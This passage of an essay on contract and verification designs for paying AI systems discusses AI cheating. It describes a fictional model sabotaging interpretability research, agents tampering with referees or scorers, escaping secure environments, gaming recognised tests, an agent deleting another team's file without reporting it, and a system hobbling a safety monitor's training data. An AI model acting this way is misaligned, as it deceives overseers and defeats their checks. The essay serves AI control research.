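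Redwood Research's essay includes a fictional model that sabotages research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because that research might expose the model's aims. Nobody bribes the model, so there is no payment to discover. If it values a false result at 9,000 and the fee is 1,000, a 91% chance of detection is needed to deter it, the same chance as with the earlier fee of 120 and deposit of 880. A developer that doesn't know the model's aims can't work out the required detection rate.

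The developer can control how much a wrong output affects. It can wait until the dispute window closes before using a result, and require a second, independent result before acting on it. It can also keep the system's output away from access permissions, monitoring software and the training of later models. If such limits reduced the model's benefit from 9,000 to 900, the required detection rate would fall to 53%. But limits also make the work less useful. Research that could change how a company trains its next model is valuable because of that influence, but the same influence would make it worth sabotaging.

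Forethought's proposal would limit how much the model wants large gains in the first place. Its example is a system whose satisfaction from *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This system gets a utility of 0.98 from $400, and no sum can give it more than 1. Forethought calculates that an offer worth about $394, or about ten cents a day as a wage, would keep it from rebelling even if it saw a 50% chance of taking control of everything and only a 51% chance of being paid.

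The same formula applies to a dispute game. Suppose the fee is $400, cheating saves no work, and a false result could bring the AI system unlimited wealth. If the system is certain the developer will pay, a detection rate of 1.8% is enough to make honesty the better choice. If it thinks the chance of payment is 90%, the required detection rate rises to 11.6%. A system that valued every dollar equally would turn down an outside gain of $1 million only if the detection rate were at least 99.96%.

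This depends on training a system to have such preferences. Forethought argues that this training is promising but hasn't shown that it is reliable. The outside benefit must also be something money can represent, and a system that simply wants one line of research to fail may not treat that failure as a form of wealth.

### Keeping the referee out of reach

A smart contract runs on thousands of computers that a solver doesn't control, but a developer's referee may run on the same network as the AI system it is judging. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan that count tampering with the scorer as a form of cheating. A system that can tamper with its referee could get paid without winning disputes, by changing the program that decides them, stopping the clock, deleting a challenge or releasing its own pay.

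The referee should therefore run on a separate machine that accepts only hashes, Merkle paths and the data for the disputed step. Bisection helps because a program that checks one operation can be small enough for people to examine line by line. A separate machine does not fully solve the problem. According to Hiscott and colleagues, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

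The AI system also has a reason to distrust the referee, because the developer is both referee and buyer and saves the fee whenever it rules against the system. An outside foundation could hold the fee and release it according to the verdict. If the developer had to publish the disputed step, the foundation could check the verdict by running that step itself.

### Planted errors and recognised tests

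Truebit secretly ordered solvers to give some wrong answers, and part of checkers' pay came from catching them. If the solver is an AI model, this means telling it to submit false work, which its developer may not want to teach it to do. Forethought points to experiments in which training models to write insecure code also made them deceptive in unrelated situations. An instruction in a single job affects a model much less than training does, but developers often train later models on records of earlier work, which could include the false answers.

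The developer can plant the errors itself by altering some of the solver's results before passing them to checkers. No model then has to give a wrong answer on purpose, but the developer is still deceiving the checkers. A developer that wants AI systems to trust its promises of payment has reason to deceive them rarely and to be open about the practice. For example, it can tell checkers that one result in ten contains a planted error without saying which ones do.

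*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead deliberately includes opportunities to cheat in the worker's tasks. Software can detect when the worker takes one, so the developer doesn't need another model to decide whether it cheated.

All such tests lose value if the model recognises them. Suppose a checker can tell planted errors from real ones, and reports 90% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones. A developer who trusts the test expects 10% of real errors to get through, but 70% do. The developer can guard against this by having a script rerun some of the jobs whose results the checker approved. For replayable jobs, the developer can also hide the solver's answer until the checker has committed to its own. The checker then can't approve a result without doing the work, unless the solver or someone else passes it the answer.

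### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

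| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a developer can't assume the same starting rate for all AI systems. The choice of model can matter more than the terms of the contract.

These rates also don't predict how often a model would cheat for pay. The scenarios offer shortcuts that an ordinary job may not, and the models have no pay to lose. A model that cheats to complete a task may stop when cheating puts its pay at risk, or cheat more when it could earn more by cheating. A model pursuing a hidden aim has a reason to behave well in anything that looks like a test and to cheat only when it cares about the result. It could then cheat very rarely but do a lot of damage each time.

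The measured rates of cheating are also uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the tests that Constantin describes, used an AI monitor to find cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The American standards agency NIST similarly says that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same.

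### One contract in full

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to run 100 training experiments. The developer has fixed the script, data and random seed for each, and uses software that gives identical results on every machine. Each experiment takes machine time worth 100. A system that invents a result could use that time for something else. The contract works as follows:

1. The developer places a bonus of 1,000 in escrow with an outside foundation, in the system's name.
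2. It releases the machine time for one experiment and adds a reward of 20 to the escrow.
3. The AI system runs the experiment, commits to its checkpoints by hash and reports the result.
4. The developer then draws a random number. With a probability of 20%, a checker built on another company's model reruns the script and commits to its own hashes before seeing the solver's. It receives 120, of which 100 covers the machine time.
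5. If the hashes differ, the two sides search for the disputed operation as in Verde, and the referee computes it. A solver that loses forfeits the whole escrow, and the contract ends. A checker that loses isn't paid.
6. The developer releases machine time for the next experiment only after it has finished any check.
7. When all the experiments are complete and the dispute window has closed, the foundation spends the escrow on the system's behalf.

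If the checker does its job properly nine times in ten, the detection rate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. On the first experiment, the system has 1,020 at stake, so by faking the result it loses 184 on average and gains 100 of machine time. By the last experiment, it has 3,000 at stake. A system that wants only the escrow and the machine time, and trusts the foundation to pay, therefore does better by being honest throughout.

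The machine time must be released gradually, because if the system could fake 20 experiments before the first check, it would gain machine time worth 2,000 and lose at most 1,400.

The developer pays 10,000 for machine time, 2,000 in rewards, the 1,000 bonus and about 2,400 for checks. This comes to 154 per experiment. More checking costs more but allows for a larger outside benefit:

| Experiments rerun | Detection rate | Checking cost per experiment | Total cost per experiment | Largest outside benefit the contract can offset on the first experiment |
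|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24 | 154 | 102 |
| 50% | 45% | 60 | 190 | 653 |
| 100% | 90% | 120 | 250 | 8,180 |

The cheapest version therefore gives very little protection against a system with its own reasons to falsify a result. Even when the checker reruns every experiment, the contract can't offset a benefit of 9,000 at the start.

Now suppose that an accepted false result costs the developer 5,000, perhaps because it leads the company to choose a faulty safety monitor. If the system cheats with probability *q* whatever the contract offers, the expected loss per experiment is

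*q* × (1 − *p*) × 5,000.

Three of Gray Swan's test rates show how much this varies. They serve only as examples of *q*:

| Cheating rate | Expected loss, 20% rerun | Expected loss, 50% rerun | Expected loss, all rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 33 | 22 | 4 |
| 8.0% | 328 | 220 | 40 |
| 62.8% | 2,575 | 1,727 | 314 |

Rerunning every experiment costs 96 more than rerunning a fifth of them, and the extra checks save the developer money only if the system cheats more than about 2.7% of the time. If the developer could reduce the harm from a false result to 500, the break-even rate would rise to about 27%.

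A second checker would cost more than it saved. If the developer reran everything twice, using checkers from different families whose errors had SynthAVE's correlation of 0.34, detection would rise from 90% to about 96%, compared with 99% if the errors were independent. At a cheating rate of 8.0%, the expected loss would fall from 40 to 16, saving 24 but adding 120 in checking costs.

The developer could also run scripts this easy to replay itself, at 100 each. The contract makes sense only if the AI system does more than run them, such as preparing the experiments, fixing failures or deciding what to try next. Rerunning a finished script doesn't check that work.

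### Correct execution and harmless work

A dispute over a training run can show that the solver used the agreed program, data and settings, but not that they were a good choice. If the AI system also selects the training data for a safety monitor, it could leave out every example of one kind of misconduct and then run the training exactly as agreed. Every checker would get the same hashes, and the developer would pay for a monitor that fails to detect that misconduct.

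The taxonomy makes a similar point about AI systems that train other models. A buyer may easily verify that training improved performance but find it hard to rule out hidden effects, such as data that gives the new model a secret loyalty. A second reviewer may also miss these effects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. If a model from the same family wrote the code, the reviewer may miss the same errors the writer did.

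The developer can reduce this risk by writing the specification and choosing the data itself, or by having people and unrelated models do so. It can also use debate to examine choices that have no single correct answer, though a verdict then depends on the judge as well as the challenger. Each choice the developer takes away from the AI system makes the job easier to verify but leaves the system with less to contribute.

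The developer also can't tell from a correct result what else the system did while producing it. A system could complete all 100 experiments honestly while using its network access to copy files. Redwood Research wants to pay AI systems not to misuse such access, but there is no agreed trace that a challenger could search to check whether a system kept that promise. The developer has to enforce it with access controls and monitoring.
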